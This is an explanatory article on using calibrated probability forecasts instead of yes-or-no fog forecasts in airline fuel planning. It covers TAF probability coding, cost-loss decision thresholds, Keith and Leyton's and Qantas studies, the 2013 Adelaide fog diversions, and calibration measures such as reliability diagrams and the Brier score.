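# Calibrated probability forecasts in aviation decisions: when yes-or-no classifiers are enough and when they are not

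## Categories, scores and probabilities in aviation forecasts

Flight dispatchers, the ground staff who plan an airline's flights, decide how much fuel to load before they know what the weather will be at the destination. They usually decide one to two hours before departure, for a landing that may be two hours or more after departure, according to Keith and Leyton's *An Experiment to Measure the Value of Statistical Probability Forecasts for Aerodromes*. If fog closes the destination, an aircraft with alternate fuel, meaning extra fuel for flying on to another airport, diverts and lands there. A crew without it must divert or turn back early, while there is still enough fuel, or in the worst case arrives with nowhere to land. But alternate fuel costs money on every flight that carries it, even when there is no fog, because the added weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel.

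A forecaster can give a dispatcher either a category, "fog" or "no fog", or a probability, such as a 10% chance of fog. Airline dispatch developed around categories, and the standard airport forecast allows little else.

Under the eCFR's *Alternate airport for destination*, the section of US federal regulations that covers domestic airline flights on instruments, a dispatcher must list at least one alternate airport unless reports or forecasts indicate a ceiling of at least 2,000 feet above the destination airport and visibility of at least 3 miles (about 4.8 km) from one hour before the estimated arrival to one hour after it. The ceiling is the height at which cloud, counted upwards from the ground, covers at least five-eighths of the sky. If the forecast is marginal at both the destination and the first alternate, the dispatcher must add a second alternate. According to *Exemption 3585*,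 from the US pilots' association AOPA, pilots remember the limits as the "1-2-3 rule": one hour either side, two thousand feet, three miles.

These limits lie well above landing minimums, the lowest ceiling and visibility in which a crew may land, so a flight that needs an alternate can still land at its destination without trouble. The rule requires an alternate when the forecast is poor, but a dispatcher may also add one when the forecast is good. The rule does not use probabilities.

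### The terminal aerodrome forecast

Dispatchers usually consult the terminal aerodrome forecast, or TAF. The US regulator, the FAA, has confirmed in a legal interpretation that a TAF is acceptable weather information for dispatching an airline flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying standards, defines a TAF in its *Meteorological Service for International Air Navigation* (2025) as a concise statement of the expected conditions at one airport over a set period, normally 6 to 30 hours. It covers surface wind, visibility, weather and cloud, along with any significant changes in them. Each new TAF cancels the last, so only one is valid at an airport at any time.

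A TAF gives visibility in metres, but a forecast change in visibility calls for a change in the TAF only if it crosses certain steps. ICAO's *PANS-MET* (2025), the volume of detailed procedures that took effect on 27 November 2025, lists these steps as 150, 350, 600, 800, 1,500 and 3,000 metres, with 5,000 added where many pilots fly by sight. Cloud bases have their own steps at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 feet. A forecast fall in visibility from 2,900 to 1,600 metres therefore calls for no change in the TAF, but a fall from 1,600 to 1,400 calls for one because it crosses the 1,500-metre step.

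Each figure is also a single best guess. The World Meteorological Organization asks pilots and dispatchers, in its guide *Aerodrome Reports and Forecasts* (2025), to read every value as the "most probable value" for the period. A forecast visibility of 8,000 metres therefore does not show whether the forecaster has ruled out fog or only thinks it less likely than clear air.

The airport forecast code expresses probability only through the PROB group. When a forecaster is not confident of a change that would matter to aircraft, the code allows the letters PROB, a percentage, a time period and the alternative conditions. In a WMO example for an invented airport, visibility is 4,000 metres in the evening and falls to 1,500 metres in mist by 0500 the next morning. The forecast also includes "PROB30 1405/1407 0800 FG", which means a 30% probability of fog with a visibility of 800 metres between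 0500 and 0700 on the 14th. (Fog, in these codes, means water droplets that cut visibility below 1,000 metres.) This PROB group doesn't change what US law requires of a dispatcher, because the evening's 4,000 metres is already under 3 miles and a flight arriving at any time that night needs an alternate. It does help the dispatcher judge how likely the crew is to need the fuel for that alternate.

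Forecasters can state only two probabilities in a TAF, 30% and 40%. ICAO has them use tens of per cent and treats anything under 30% as too small to mention. It also directs that a change with a probability of 50% or more "should not be considered a probability", so the forecaster writes it as an expected change instead. As a result, a 2% chance of fog and a 25% chance are both left out of the TAF, and a 55% chance and a 99% chance can appear in identical code. Trend forecasts, the two-hour outlooks that forecasters attach to airport weather reports, may not carry PROB groups.

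The code word TEMPO, for "temporarily", describes fluctuations that last less than an hour each and cover less than half of the period in total. It is easy to mistake for a probability, but a forecaster who writes TEMPO alone is confident that the fluctuations will happen. PROB30 TEMPO means a 30% chance of such fluctuations.

US practice narrows the scale further. The National Weather Service's instruction to its forecasters, *Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (2024), allows only one probability group, PROB30, and only for thunderstorms or precipitation and the poor visibility or low cloud that comes with them. A US TAF therefore has no code for a 30% or 40% chance of fog on a dry, still morning.

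The dispatcher then has to turn a PROB group back into a yes or a no, and authorities differ on how. For airline planning in Britain, the CAA's *AMC3 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme*, guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority in force since 30 October 2025, goes by the kind of weather:

- A PROB30 or PROB40 group for lasting conditions such as fog, mist or continuous rain counts in full at the destination.
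- The same group for passing showers or thunderstorms does not count.
- Planners may disregard any deterioration under PROB TEMPO.
- A PROB group for better weather never counts.

In British fuel planning, a 30% chance of fog counts as much as a firm forecast of fog, while a 30% chance of a thunderstorm is ignored. The National Weather Service assumes that the lowest condition anywhere in a TAF drives users' decisions, whatever conditional wording surrounds it, so it asks forecasters to use PROB30 and TEMPO sparingly. AOPA describes an exemption that approved US airlines can use when only the conditional part of a TAF puts the weather below landing minimums.

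### Point classifiers, scores and probability forecasts

A point classifier is a model or a human forecaster that outputs only a category, such as "fog" or "no fog". Most point classifiers that run on a computer first compute a number, called a score. A fog model might use the evening's humidity, wind and temperature to compute a score of 2.7 for one night and 0.4 for another, with higher scores for nights that look more like past foggy ones. The scores rank the nights, but a score of 2.7 cannot be a probability of fog, and even a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily one.

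The cut-off is the value that divides scores into categories. With a cut-off of 2, the first night is classed as "fog" and the second as "no fog", and the scores themselves are usually not passed on. The US alternate rule treats the forecast visibility in a TAF as a score, with a cut-off of 3 miles between "alternate" and "no alternate". A threshold, by contrast, is the probability at or above which a decision maker acts, so it makes sense only if there is a probability to compare it with.

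A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. Keith and Leyton produced such forecasts for flights into three large US airports, using statistical equations fitted to past hourly observations from weather stations around the country. The event was a low ceiling or poor visibility, with limits taken from the alternate rule. The forecasts can be used without adjustment only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, the event occurs in about 10% of the cases given a 10% probability.

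Probability forecasts are not new to aviation, though few dispatchers have worked with them. Guinn (2012) noted that two US government forecast centres had already put aviation probability products on the internet, but that the FAA generally did not recognise them for operational use. By 2024 the Swiss national weather service, MeteoSwiss, was giving its aviation customers single-value predictions together with the probabilities of crossing set limits. Even so, *Redefining decision making* (Barras, Attinger and colleagues, 2024), the service's account of its plans to go further, described probabilistic data as largely unknown to those customers.

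### A worked example: 1,000 days of fog forecasts

In this invented example, an airline runs one early flight a day to an airport where fog sometimes forms overnight, and the dispatcher must decide each day whether to load alternate fuel. "Fog" means any weather below landing minimums at the time of arrival. A forecaster issues a calibrated probability of fog every day for 1,000 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, the forecaster uses only three values (1%, 10% and 60%), and fog occurs exactly as often as forecast. Real forecasts take many more values, and real counts would scatter around the stated percentages.

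A point classifier uses the same information as the forecaster but outputs only the more likely outcome, which is "fog" when the probability of fog is above one half and "no fog" otherwise.

| Probability of fog | Days | Days with fog | Days without fog | Point classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 | no fog |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 135 | no fog |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | fog |
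| All days | 1,000 | 53 | 947 | |

Fog occurs on 53 days in 1,000, so its base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases, is 5.3%. A yes-or-no forecast of fog has four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by fog, a false alarm is a warning followed by no fog, a miss is fog without a warning, and a correct negative is no warning and no fog. If the dispatcher loads alternate fuel whenever the classifier predicts fog, and only then, the fuel decision has the same four outcomes.

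| | Fog | No fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "fog" | 30 hits | 20 false alarms | 50 |
| Output "no fog" | 23 misses | 927 correct negatives | 950 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

Several easily confused percentages can be calculated from this table. The classifier is right on 957 days, or 95.7%, but a classifier that always predicted "no fog" would be right on 947. Fog is so rare that nearly all the correct answers are easy ones. The classifier catches 30 of the 53 fogs, a hit rate of 57%. Of its 50 warnings, 20 are false, and forecasters call this 40% the false alarm ratio. The same 20 false alarms are 2.1% of the 947 clear days, which is called the false alarm rate. Anyone who quotes a percentage for false alarms should say which of the two they mean.

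Of the 23 misses, 8 fall on the 800 days with a 1% chance of fog and 15 on the 150 days with a 10% chance. A dispatcher who receives only categories sees "no fog" on all 950 days and cannot tell which have the higher chance. Lowering the classifier's cut-off to include the 10% days would turn 15 misses into hits and add 135 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of carrying alternate fuel compared with the cost of meeting fog without it.

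A TAF that followed ICAO's wording would help this dispatcher no more than the classifier does. The forecaster would leave fog out when its probability was 1% or 10%, because both are under 30%, and would write it as an expected change when its probability was 60%. Fog would therefore be in the TAF on the same 50 days that the classifier flags. PROB30 and PROB40 would never appear, because none of the three probabilities is between 30% and 50%.

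Other aviation decisions have the same form, but the consequences of error and the time available differ. Air traffic managers hold flights at their departure airports when they expect bad weather to reduce the landing rate at the destination, and the lost time cannot be recovered if the delay proves unnecessary. After a volcanic eruption, airlines choose routes around the ash, and here ICAO does instruct the ash advisory centres to forecast the probabilities that concentrations will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. A collision avoidance system in the cockpit has only seconds to predict where a nearby aircraft is heading and issue an instruction to climb or descend, if one is needed.

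## Setting the decision threshold from the costs of error

Whether the dispatcher in the worked example should load alternate fuel on the 10% days depends on the cost of loading it and the cost of meeting fog without it. Suppose the first is $500 per flight and the second is $10,000, both made-up figures like the rest of the example. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss if the event happens and no one has acted, and assume for now that acting prevents the whole loss.

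Take only the days on which the forecaster gives the same probability of fog, p. If the dispatcher loads the fuel on all of them, each day costs C, whether fog comes or not. If the dispatcher leaves it off, fog comes on a fraction p of the days and costs L each time, and the other days cost nothing. The average is p × L per day, which is the expected cost of not acting. Loading the fuel is cheaper when

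C < p × L, or, after dividing both sides by L, p > C/L.

The threshold is the cost-loss ratio, C/L, because the two choices have the same expected cost when p = C/L. In the example, it is 500/10,000, or 5%. The derivation assumes calibrated forecasts, meaning that fog comes on a fraction p of the days given probability p. It also assumes a single, final choice, so a dispatcher who can wait for a newer forecast may need a different threshold.

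Leaving the fuel off has an expected cost of $100 on a 1% day, less than the $500 for loading it. That expected cost rises to $1,000 on a 10% day and $6,000 on a 60% day, so the dispatcher should load the fuel on both. Over the 1,000 days, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Days with fuel | Cost of fuel | Fogs met without fuel | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 0 | $0 | 53 | $530,000 | $530,000 |
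| Always load | 1,000 | $500,000 | 0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Load when the point classifier outputs "fog" | 50 | $25,000 | 23 | $230,000 | $255,000 |
| Load at a probability of 5% or more | 200 | $100,000 | 8 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Load only on the days when fog will come | 53 | $26,500 | 0 | $0 | $26,500 |

The last row would require perfect foresight. The 5% threshold costs $75,000 less than the point classifier, although it makes far more errors (155 false alarms and 8 misses, compared with 20 false alarms and 23 misses). The 135 extra false alarms cost $500 each, but the 15 misses avoided would have cost $10,000 each. The base rate of fog affects every total except that of always loading, but it does not affect the threshold.

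Meteorologists have used this reasoning for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the decision rule to Thompson and Brier in 1955. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, written for the RAND Corporation, concluded that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them in a better form, even without any gain in skill.

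Carter also worked out that a yes-or-no forecast that always names the likelier outcome uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only for a user whose protection costs half as much as the loss it prevents. Few users have that ratio. The cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected from earlier studies include 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.125 for winter road gritting and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft.

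### When acting does not remove the whole loss

Alternate fuel does not make fog harmless, because an aircraft that carries it still has to divert. Each of the four outcomes therefore needs its own cost. Loading the fuel is the cheaper choice when

p × hit cost + (1 − p) × false alarm cost < p × miss cost + (1 − p) × correct negative cost.

Collecting the terms with p on one side and those with (1 − p) on the other gives

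p/(1 − p) > (false alarm cost − correct negative cost) / (miss cost − hit cost).

The left side is the odds of fog. The right side is the extra cost of loading fuel on a clear day, divided by the extra cost of not having it on a foggy one. Ross Keith of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology calls this the cost ratio, CR. The odds exceed CR exactly when p exceeds CR/(1 + CR), so that is the threshold.

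In the simple case, a hit and a false alarm both cost C, a miss costs L and a correct negative costs nothing. Then CR is C/(L − C) and 1 + CR is L/(L − C), so CR/(1 + CR) is C/L. With the example's figures, CR is 500/9,500 = 0.0526, and 0.0526/1.0526 is 5% again. The miss cost in Keith's formula must be net of what a hit would have cost. Using the full $10,000 gives 4.8%, a harmless error here, but if C were half of L, the same error would give 33% instead of the correct 50%.

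The cost of the diversion itself does not affect the threshold, for the same reason. Suppose that a crew with alternate fuel pays $6,000 to divert, so that a hit costs $6,500, and that a crew without it pays $16,000. The net miss cost is still $9,500 and the threshold is still 5%. Richardson describes the general ratio as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. From here on, the example's $10,000 refers to that preventable part.

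Keith derived his formula differently, from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick a signal out of noise. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, model a forecaster's evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for occasions when bad weather follows and one for occasions when it does not. The forecaster says yes when the evidence passes some point on the scale. Lowering that point raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Keith and Mason wrote the expected cost of errors as a function of the point and found that it is lowest where the probability of bad weather is CR/(1 + CR), whatever the forecaster's skill and the base rate.

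### What the threshold was worth on one Qantas route

For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas gave Keith and Mason a false alarm cost of $1,390 and a net miss cost of $10,535. The ratio of these costs (CR) is 0.132, which gives a threshold of 11.7%. The event was weather below Melbourne's alternate minimum, the limit used in Australia to determine whether an aircraft must carry extra fuel.

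Leyton and Keith explain how to work out such costs in the University of Oklahoma's *Forecast decision system and method*, a patent on the threshold method granted in 2007. If the forecast for Melbourne is good, the crew leaves Singapore without alternate fuel. When the aircraft passes level with Adelaide, the crew checks Melbourne's weather and diverts to Adelaide if conditions are below the alternate minimum. A crew with alternate fuel can fly on, attempt a landing and return to Adelaide if it fails. In thirty years of observations, Melbourne's weather ruled out a landing on only 28% of the occasions when it was below the alternate minimum. A hit therefore costs only the fuel 72% of the time and a full diversion the other 28%. The miss cost is the cost of a diversion minus the average cost of a hit.

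The TAFs that Qantas received were based on a much lower threshold. Keith and Mason estimated from the Melbourne forecasters' hit and false alarm rates that they forecast below-minimum weather once they thought it about 2% likely, which Keith and Mason attributed to how forecasters perceive the consequences of a miss. For this flight, a 2% threshold makes sense only if a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, or about $68,000. That is more than six times the figure used by the airline, which, unlike the forecasters, pays for the fuel.

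Keith and Mason calculated that, with the forecasters' skill held constant, raising the threshold from 2% to 11.7% cut the average cost of errors from $231 to $128 per flight, or about 45%. This comparison comes from a model with one route's costs, but it isolates the effect of the threshold because nothing else changes. They also found that a loss of skill did relatively little damage once the threshold was right. A short flight from Sydney to Melbourne had a threshold of 0.8%, so no single yes-or-no forecast could have suited both flights.

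### Keith and Leyton's experiment with American Airlines

The largest test compared probability forecasts with real TAFs. Keith and Leyton studied 18 daily domestic flights into three hub airports between April 2002 and May 2003, about 7,500 flights in all. They chose the flights with the airline to vary distance and time of day. The airline was American Airlines, according to the journal version, *An experiment to measure the value of statistical probability forecasts for airports* (Keith and Leyton, 2007).

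Keith and Leyton calculated a separate threshold for each of the 18 daily flights from the airline's operating costs. For each departure, their statistical equations gave the probability that the weather around the time of arrival would be bad enough to require an alternate, using only observations available when the dispatcher planned the flight. If the probability reached the flight's threshold, the simulated dispatcher loaded extra fuel. A second simulated dispatcher followed the TAF and the federal alternate rule. They then added up what each method would have cost. Grouping their 18 results by destination gives this comparison, in 2003 dollars.

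| Destination | Daily flights | Cost using TAFs | Cost using probabilities | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport 1 | 4 | $328,533 | $267,261 | 19% |
| Airport 2 | 6 | $263,832 | $94,158 | 64% |
| Airport 3 | 8 | $418,524 | $222,509 | 47% |
| All | 18 | $1,010,889 | $583,928 | 42% |

Using the probabilities cost less for all 18 flights. Savings over the 14 months ranged from about $8,000 to $42,000 per daily flight and averaged about $23,000. Savings were smaller at Airport 1, which received only flights of 1,100 miles or more, but distance alone does not explain the difference, since a 1,450-mile flight into Airport 2 saved 74%.

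Keith and Leyton extrapolated the average saving to the 2,000 to 3,000 daily flights of a major carrier and estimated a total of nearly $50 million a year. At about $20,000 a year for each daily flight, the total would be $41 million to $61 million. But 18 flights into three hubs are not a random sample of an airline's network, and the saving differed more than threefold between those hubs, so the projection is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

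The cause of the saving is harder to determine. In the conference paper, Keith and Leyton credited it to the move from a categorical forecast to a probabilistic one. In the journal version, they wrote that it was "probably" due to a better balance between false alarms and misses for each flight, not to more accurate forecasts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the probability forecasts came from the statistical equations and not from the TAF forecasters, and earlier work had shown that such equations do well at short range. Keith and Leyton also noted that human airport forecasts generally fail to beat persistence, the assumption that present weather will continue, for the first three to six hours, when most domestic flights are planned and flown.

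The test may also be flawed, because the observations used to develop the equations ran from January 1997 to July 2003, which includes all 14 months of the comparison. The conference paper does not mention holding those months back, and equations usually look somewhat better on data used to fit them.

A cleaner experiment would add a third dispatcher, who receives the same statistical forecasts but only as "yes" or "no", with one cut-off for every flight. The gap between the first and third dispatchers would then measure the value of flight-specific thresholds, and the gap between the third and second would measure the value of better forecasts. Without that experiment, the Qantas calculation and the invented example are the better evidence that the threshold matters by itself, because only the use of the information changes in both. The saving is 45% in one and 29% in the other.

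### Costs that are hard to know

Airlines have no ready list of miss costs, and small details can change those costs a great deal. Leyton and Keith describe a Qantas Boeing 767 flying from Tokyo to Perth, near the limit of its range. If the Perth forecast calls for alternate fuel and the aircraft is full, the crew must land at Darwin to refuel. A false alarm then costs far more than some extra fuel, and the threshold rises from about 2% to about 20%.

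Two later studies ran into the same difficulty. Steinheimer (2019), in *Decision support for air traffic management based on probabilistic weather forecasts*, tried cost-loss decisions for arrivals at Vienna and found that the calculated cost of delay was very sensitive to small changes in the input data. A simpler measure, the balance between arriving traffic and the airport's capacity, was more robust. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Value of Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts at Incheon Airport, South Korea*, applied a cost-loss model to 374,716 international arrivals between 2017 and 2019. They valued the airport's TAFs at $2.2 million a year under one assumed rule for discretionary fuel, the extra fuel an airline chooses to carry, and at $20.1 million under another. They did not compare the TAFs with probability forecasts, so their result does not help to divide up the American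 Airlines saving.

Deciding well, however, requires much less precise cost estimates than valuing a forecast does. A wrong choice at probability p costs the difference between C and p × L, which is small near the threshold. Suppose the airline in the example has underestimated L, which is really $12,500, so the right threshold is 4% rather than 5%. On a day with a 4.5% chance of fog, the dispatcher will wrongly leave the fuel off, at an expected cost of $562.50, when loading it would have cost $500. With the example's three probabilities, the decisions change only if L is below $5,000 or above $50,000.

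Keith and Mason's figures are consistent with this. The Melbourne forecasters overstated probabilities, so an 11.7% threshold applied to their forecasts would have worked like one of about 7%. Errors would then have cost $135 per flight. Being off by a factor of two thus added only $7 to the cost at the best threshold, while being off by a factor of six, as the TAFs were, nearly doubled it.

A decision still depends on a threshold even when no one estimates the costs of error. A dispatcher who follows a yes-or-no forecast is using the forecaster's threshold.

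Setting a threshold is harder if costs depend on what happened the day before. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a study of weather hazards in cities, adds penalties for compounding losses and for trust lost after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of forecasts depends heavily on such assumptions. Similarly, a diversion might cost an airline more if an earlier one has already left its crews and aircraft out of place.

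### Fuel rules

A dispatcher who knows the costs exactly is still not allowed to simply minimise expected cost. The eCFR alternate rule lets the dispatcher carry more fuel than it requires but not less, whatever the probability or the cost of the fuel. In Keith and Leyton's simulation, the probability replaced the TAF in decisions both to add fuel and to leave it off. A real dispatcher therefore could not have obtained any part of the $426,961 that came from flying without an alternate when the TAF required one, and Keith and Leyton do not report how large that part was. Keith and Mason's conditions for airlines to benefit included regulators' consent, airlines' ability to specify their costs and forecasters' ability to give reliable probabilities.

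The obstacle is smaller for thresholds below the regulator's. In the worked example, all of the $75,000 comes from adding fuel on the 10% days, which no fuel rule forbids. A TAF written to ICAO's wording would not mention fog on those days, but Australia has a forecast for such low probabilities. Since 1997, its forecasters have issued a "code grey" for major airports when the chance of a thunderstorm or below-minimum weather is between 1% and 29%, according to Phan (2007), in *Deriving 'value' from high impact weather forecasts*. A code grey does not oblige an airline to carry alternate fuel. Phan reports more efficient flight planning and lower fuel requirements, especially for long-haul aircraft flying into Australia.

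### Losses that resist pricing

On the morning of 18 June 2013, two Boeing 737s, one from Qantas and one from Virgin Australia, were flying to Adelaide. The Bureau of Meteorology had issued a code grey with a 20% probability of fog there, and its briefing repeated the figure alongside the aerodrome forecast (TAF) that both crews used for planning. The TAF itself did not mention fog. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation summary, *Two Boeing 737s land below minima after diverting due to fog* (2016), records that both crews loaded enough fuel to meet company policy and the regulations.

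When fog closed Adelaide, a Qantas flight and a Virgin flight diverted to Mildura, where forecasters had dropped fog from the TAF several hours earlier. Visibility at Mildura then fell from about 12 kilometres to less than 1,500 metres within a minute. Neither crew had the fuel to go elsewhere. The Qantas crew landed after descending below the minimum height for the approach. The Virgin crew abandoned one approach, told the cabin to prepare for an emergency landing and landed on the second. Their aircraft had 535 kilograms of fuel left at shutdown, according to the ATSB interim report.

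A 20% chance of fog is above every fuel-loading ratio in Richardson's range of 1% to 12%, so an airline that followed the cost-loss rule would probably have loaded alternate fuel for Adelaide. That might not have been enough, because the airline could have chosen Mildura as the alternate. The case also shows a gap in Keith's miss cost, which covers diversions but not accidents because it assumes that a diverting aircraft has somewhere safe to land.

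The arithmetic for including accidents is simple. Suppose that one fog encounter in 10,000 without alternate fuel ends in an accident that costs $500 million, counting lives at whatever value the airline or regulator uses. This adds $50,000 to the average loss, raising L to $60,000 and lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.8%, so the dispatcher should load alternate fuel every day. If the accident rate is one in 100,000, L is $15,000 and the threshold is 3.3%, so the dispatcher should again omit the extra fuel on days with a 1% chance of fog. Such accidents are so rare that an airline cannot tell from its own records which rate is right, and many people would object to the $500 million as well.

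Choosing a threshold puts an implicit price on an accident, even for people who object to pricing accidents. If protection costs C and the threshold is p, the implied loss is C/p. A dispatcher who loads $500 worth of extra fuel only when the chance of fog is at least 1% is therefore treating an unprotected encounter as a $50,000 loss. The calculation does not justify that figure, but it lets the people responsible see it and argue about it.

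### Risk aversion and safety floors

The cost-loss rule minimises the long-run average cost, which suits a large airline that can spread a $10,000 loss over thousands of flights. A small operator might not survive three such losses in a month. Richardson handles this with utility, a scale of how good each outcome is for the user, on which the best outcome (no extra fuel, no fog) scores 1 and the worst (the full loss) scores 0. The threshold is then 1 minus the utility of paying C. For a user who cares only about average cost, paying $500 has a utility of 0.95, so the threshold is 5%, as before. A risk-averse user might give paying $500 a utility of 0.97, and so acts once the probability of fog reaches 3%.

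Users can find the decision threshold without putting a price on any outcome. An analyst offers a hypothetical choice between paying for extra fuel for certain and accepting a given risk of the worst outcome, then varies the risk until the user has no preference. The risk at that point is the threshold. The user must still rank the outcomes and answer sensibly about small probabilities, which people do not always do.

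Carter tested a different cautious strategy, for operators with little capital who fear a run of losses. These operators allow for error in the forecast probability by acting on the less favourable end of its confidence range, so they protect more often. Using five-hour ceiling forecasts for Seattle and a table of costs drawn up with aircraft operators, Carter found that this strategy cost 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented, compared with 10.3% for the strategy with the lowest expected cost. The figure was 13.2% for operators who had only a categorical forecast and were cautious by assuming weather one category worse.

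For accidents, a fixed limit on probability is often easier to defend than a utility. The operator or regulator sets the highest probability of fog at which a flight may leave without alternate fuel, and the dispatcher minimises expected cost within that limit. The dispatcher therefore uses the lower of C/L and the limit as the threshold. In the worked example, a limit of 2% changes nothing, because no forecast falls between 2% and 5%. A limit of 0.5% means loading fuel every day, which raises the total from $180,000 to $500,000 and avoids 8 encounters with fog, at an extra cost of $40,000 each. The regulator can raise the limit if that is too much to pay.

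Existing fuel rules set limits in feet and miles rather than as probabilities. The alternate minimums are higher than the landing minimums, which leaves room for some forecast error. ATSB's *The effect of Australian aviation weather forecasts on aircraft operations* (2017) supports keeping that margin for decisions in the air as well. At Adelaide and Mildura, using the alternate minimum instead of the landing minimum for all decisions considerably improved a flight's chances of avoiding unexpected weather too poor for landing. Limits of this kind do not need calibrated probabilities, but limits written as percentages do. If fog occurs on 6% of the days when the forecaster gives it a 2% chance, a 2% limit allows three times the risk the regulator intended.

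## What calibration means and how it is measured

The cost-loss threshold and the regulator's percentage limit both depend on events forecast at 2% happening about 2% of the time. A single day cannot confirm or refute this, because fog after a 2% forecast may be one of the two expected cases in a hundred. Checking calibration therefore requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

Let Y be 1 on a day with fog and 0 on a day without, and let P be the probability that the forecaster issues, which changes from day to day. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every value p that the forecaster uses,

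Pr(Y = 1 | P = p) = p.

In words, fog comes on a fraction p of the days on which the forecaster states p. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the same definition for a trained model, with the model's output in place of P. The definition groups days only by the number issued. Days that get a 10% forecast may differ greatly in humidity and wind, and calibration constrains only their combined frequency of fog.

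Calibration makes costs predictable. In the worked example, a dispatcher with a 5% threshold can calculate the $180,000 total cost for the 1,000 days from the forecasts alone, without knowing which days had fog. Suppose a second forecaster sorts the days into the same three groups but understates the chance of fog, stating 0.5%, 4% and 30% instead of 1%, 10% and 60%. The dispatcher then loads extra fuel on only 50 days and expects to pay $125,000, but the actual cost is $255,000.

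*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves the general result that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to choose the action with the best expected result. That expected result equals the average result obtained. Both claims hold on average over all days with the same forecast, not for each day separately.

### Accuracy, ranking and resolution

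Accuracy is the share of cases in which the category is right. With a 50% threshold, the forecasts in the worked example are right on 95.7% of days. Accuracy would be the same if the forecaster had stated 45% instead of 1% on the days with a 1% forecast, because both are below the threshold.

Ranking ability means giving foggy days higher forecasts than clear ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from high to low. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen foggy day has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen clear day, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for forecasts with no ranking ability and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the worked example, both forecasters put the days in the same order and have an AUC of 0.88, but the second one's forecasts cost the airline $75,000 more.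 Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that adjusting the probabilities without changing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from ties. The AUC therefore cannot detect miscalibration that leaves the order intact.

Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases with a high event frequency from cases with a low one. A third forecaster who states 5.3% every day is perfectly calibrated, because fog comes on 53 days in 1,000, but has no resolution. Using this forecast, a dispatcher with a 5% threshold would load fuel every day, at a cost of $500,000, and one with a 6% threshold would never load it.

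### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows how well forecasts are calibrated. The analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency on the vertical axis against the group's average forecast on the horizontal axis. Calibrated forecasts give points on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that the event happens more often than forecast, and a point below it means that the event happens less often. All three of the second forecaster's points lie above the diagonal, since the event happened 1% of the time after a forecast of 0.5%, 10% after 4% and 60% after 30%. Overconfident forecasts give a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. Where the curve is horizontal, the event is equally frequent across different forecasts, so the differences between those forecasts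 carry no information. Most diagrams also include a small histogram of the number of forecasts behind each point.

The worked example has only three forecast values, so the groups are obvious. A statistical model may never issue the same value twice, in which case the analyst has to choose bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots differed drastically. Their alternative derives the bins from the data, assuming only that the event does not become rarer as the forecast rises. An algorithm goes through the forecasts in increasing order and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops, until no drop remains.

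Even with sensible bins, observed frequencies vary by chance. If fog comes on 15 of 150 days, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is about 6% to 16%. For 8 fogs in 800 days it is about 0.4% to 2%, and for 30 in 50 it is about 45% to 74%. The perfect match in the worked example is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, but it is enough for the fuel decision, because the first and third intervals lie entirely above the 5% threshold and the second lies entirely below it.

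Two kinds of band show this uncertainty on the diagram. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show how far the points would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Confidence bands surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve could be. The usual methods for both assume that days are independent, but fog often comes in spells, so the bands should be wider than these methods make them.

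### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. On the 50 days with a 60% forecast, each of the 30 foggy days adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the 20 clear days adds 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 12. The 10% days add 13.5 and the 1% days add 7.92. The sum over all days is 33.42, or 0.0334 per day.

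Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this score splits into three parts. Suppose that the forecaster issues the value p on n of the N days, that fog comes on a fraction f of those n days, and that b is the base rate. Then, adding over all the values that the forecaster uses,

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − p)² − Σ (n/N)(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first part is called reliability, a confusing name because it is a penalty and zero is best. The second is resolution, which lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is. In the worked example,

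- reliability is 0, because f equals p in every group;
- resolution is 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.053)² + 0.15 × (0.10 − 0.053)² + 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.053)² = 0.0168;
- uncertainty is 0.053 × 0.947 = 0.0502.

The sum is 0 − 0.0168 + 0.0502 = 0.0334, as before.

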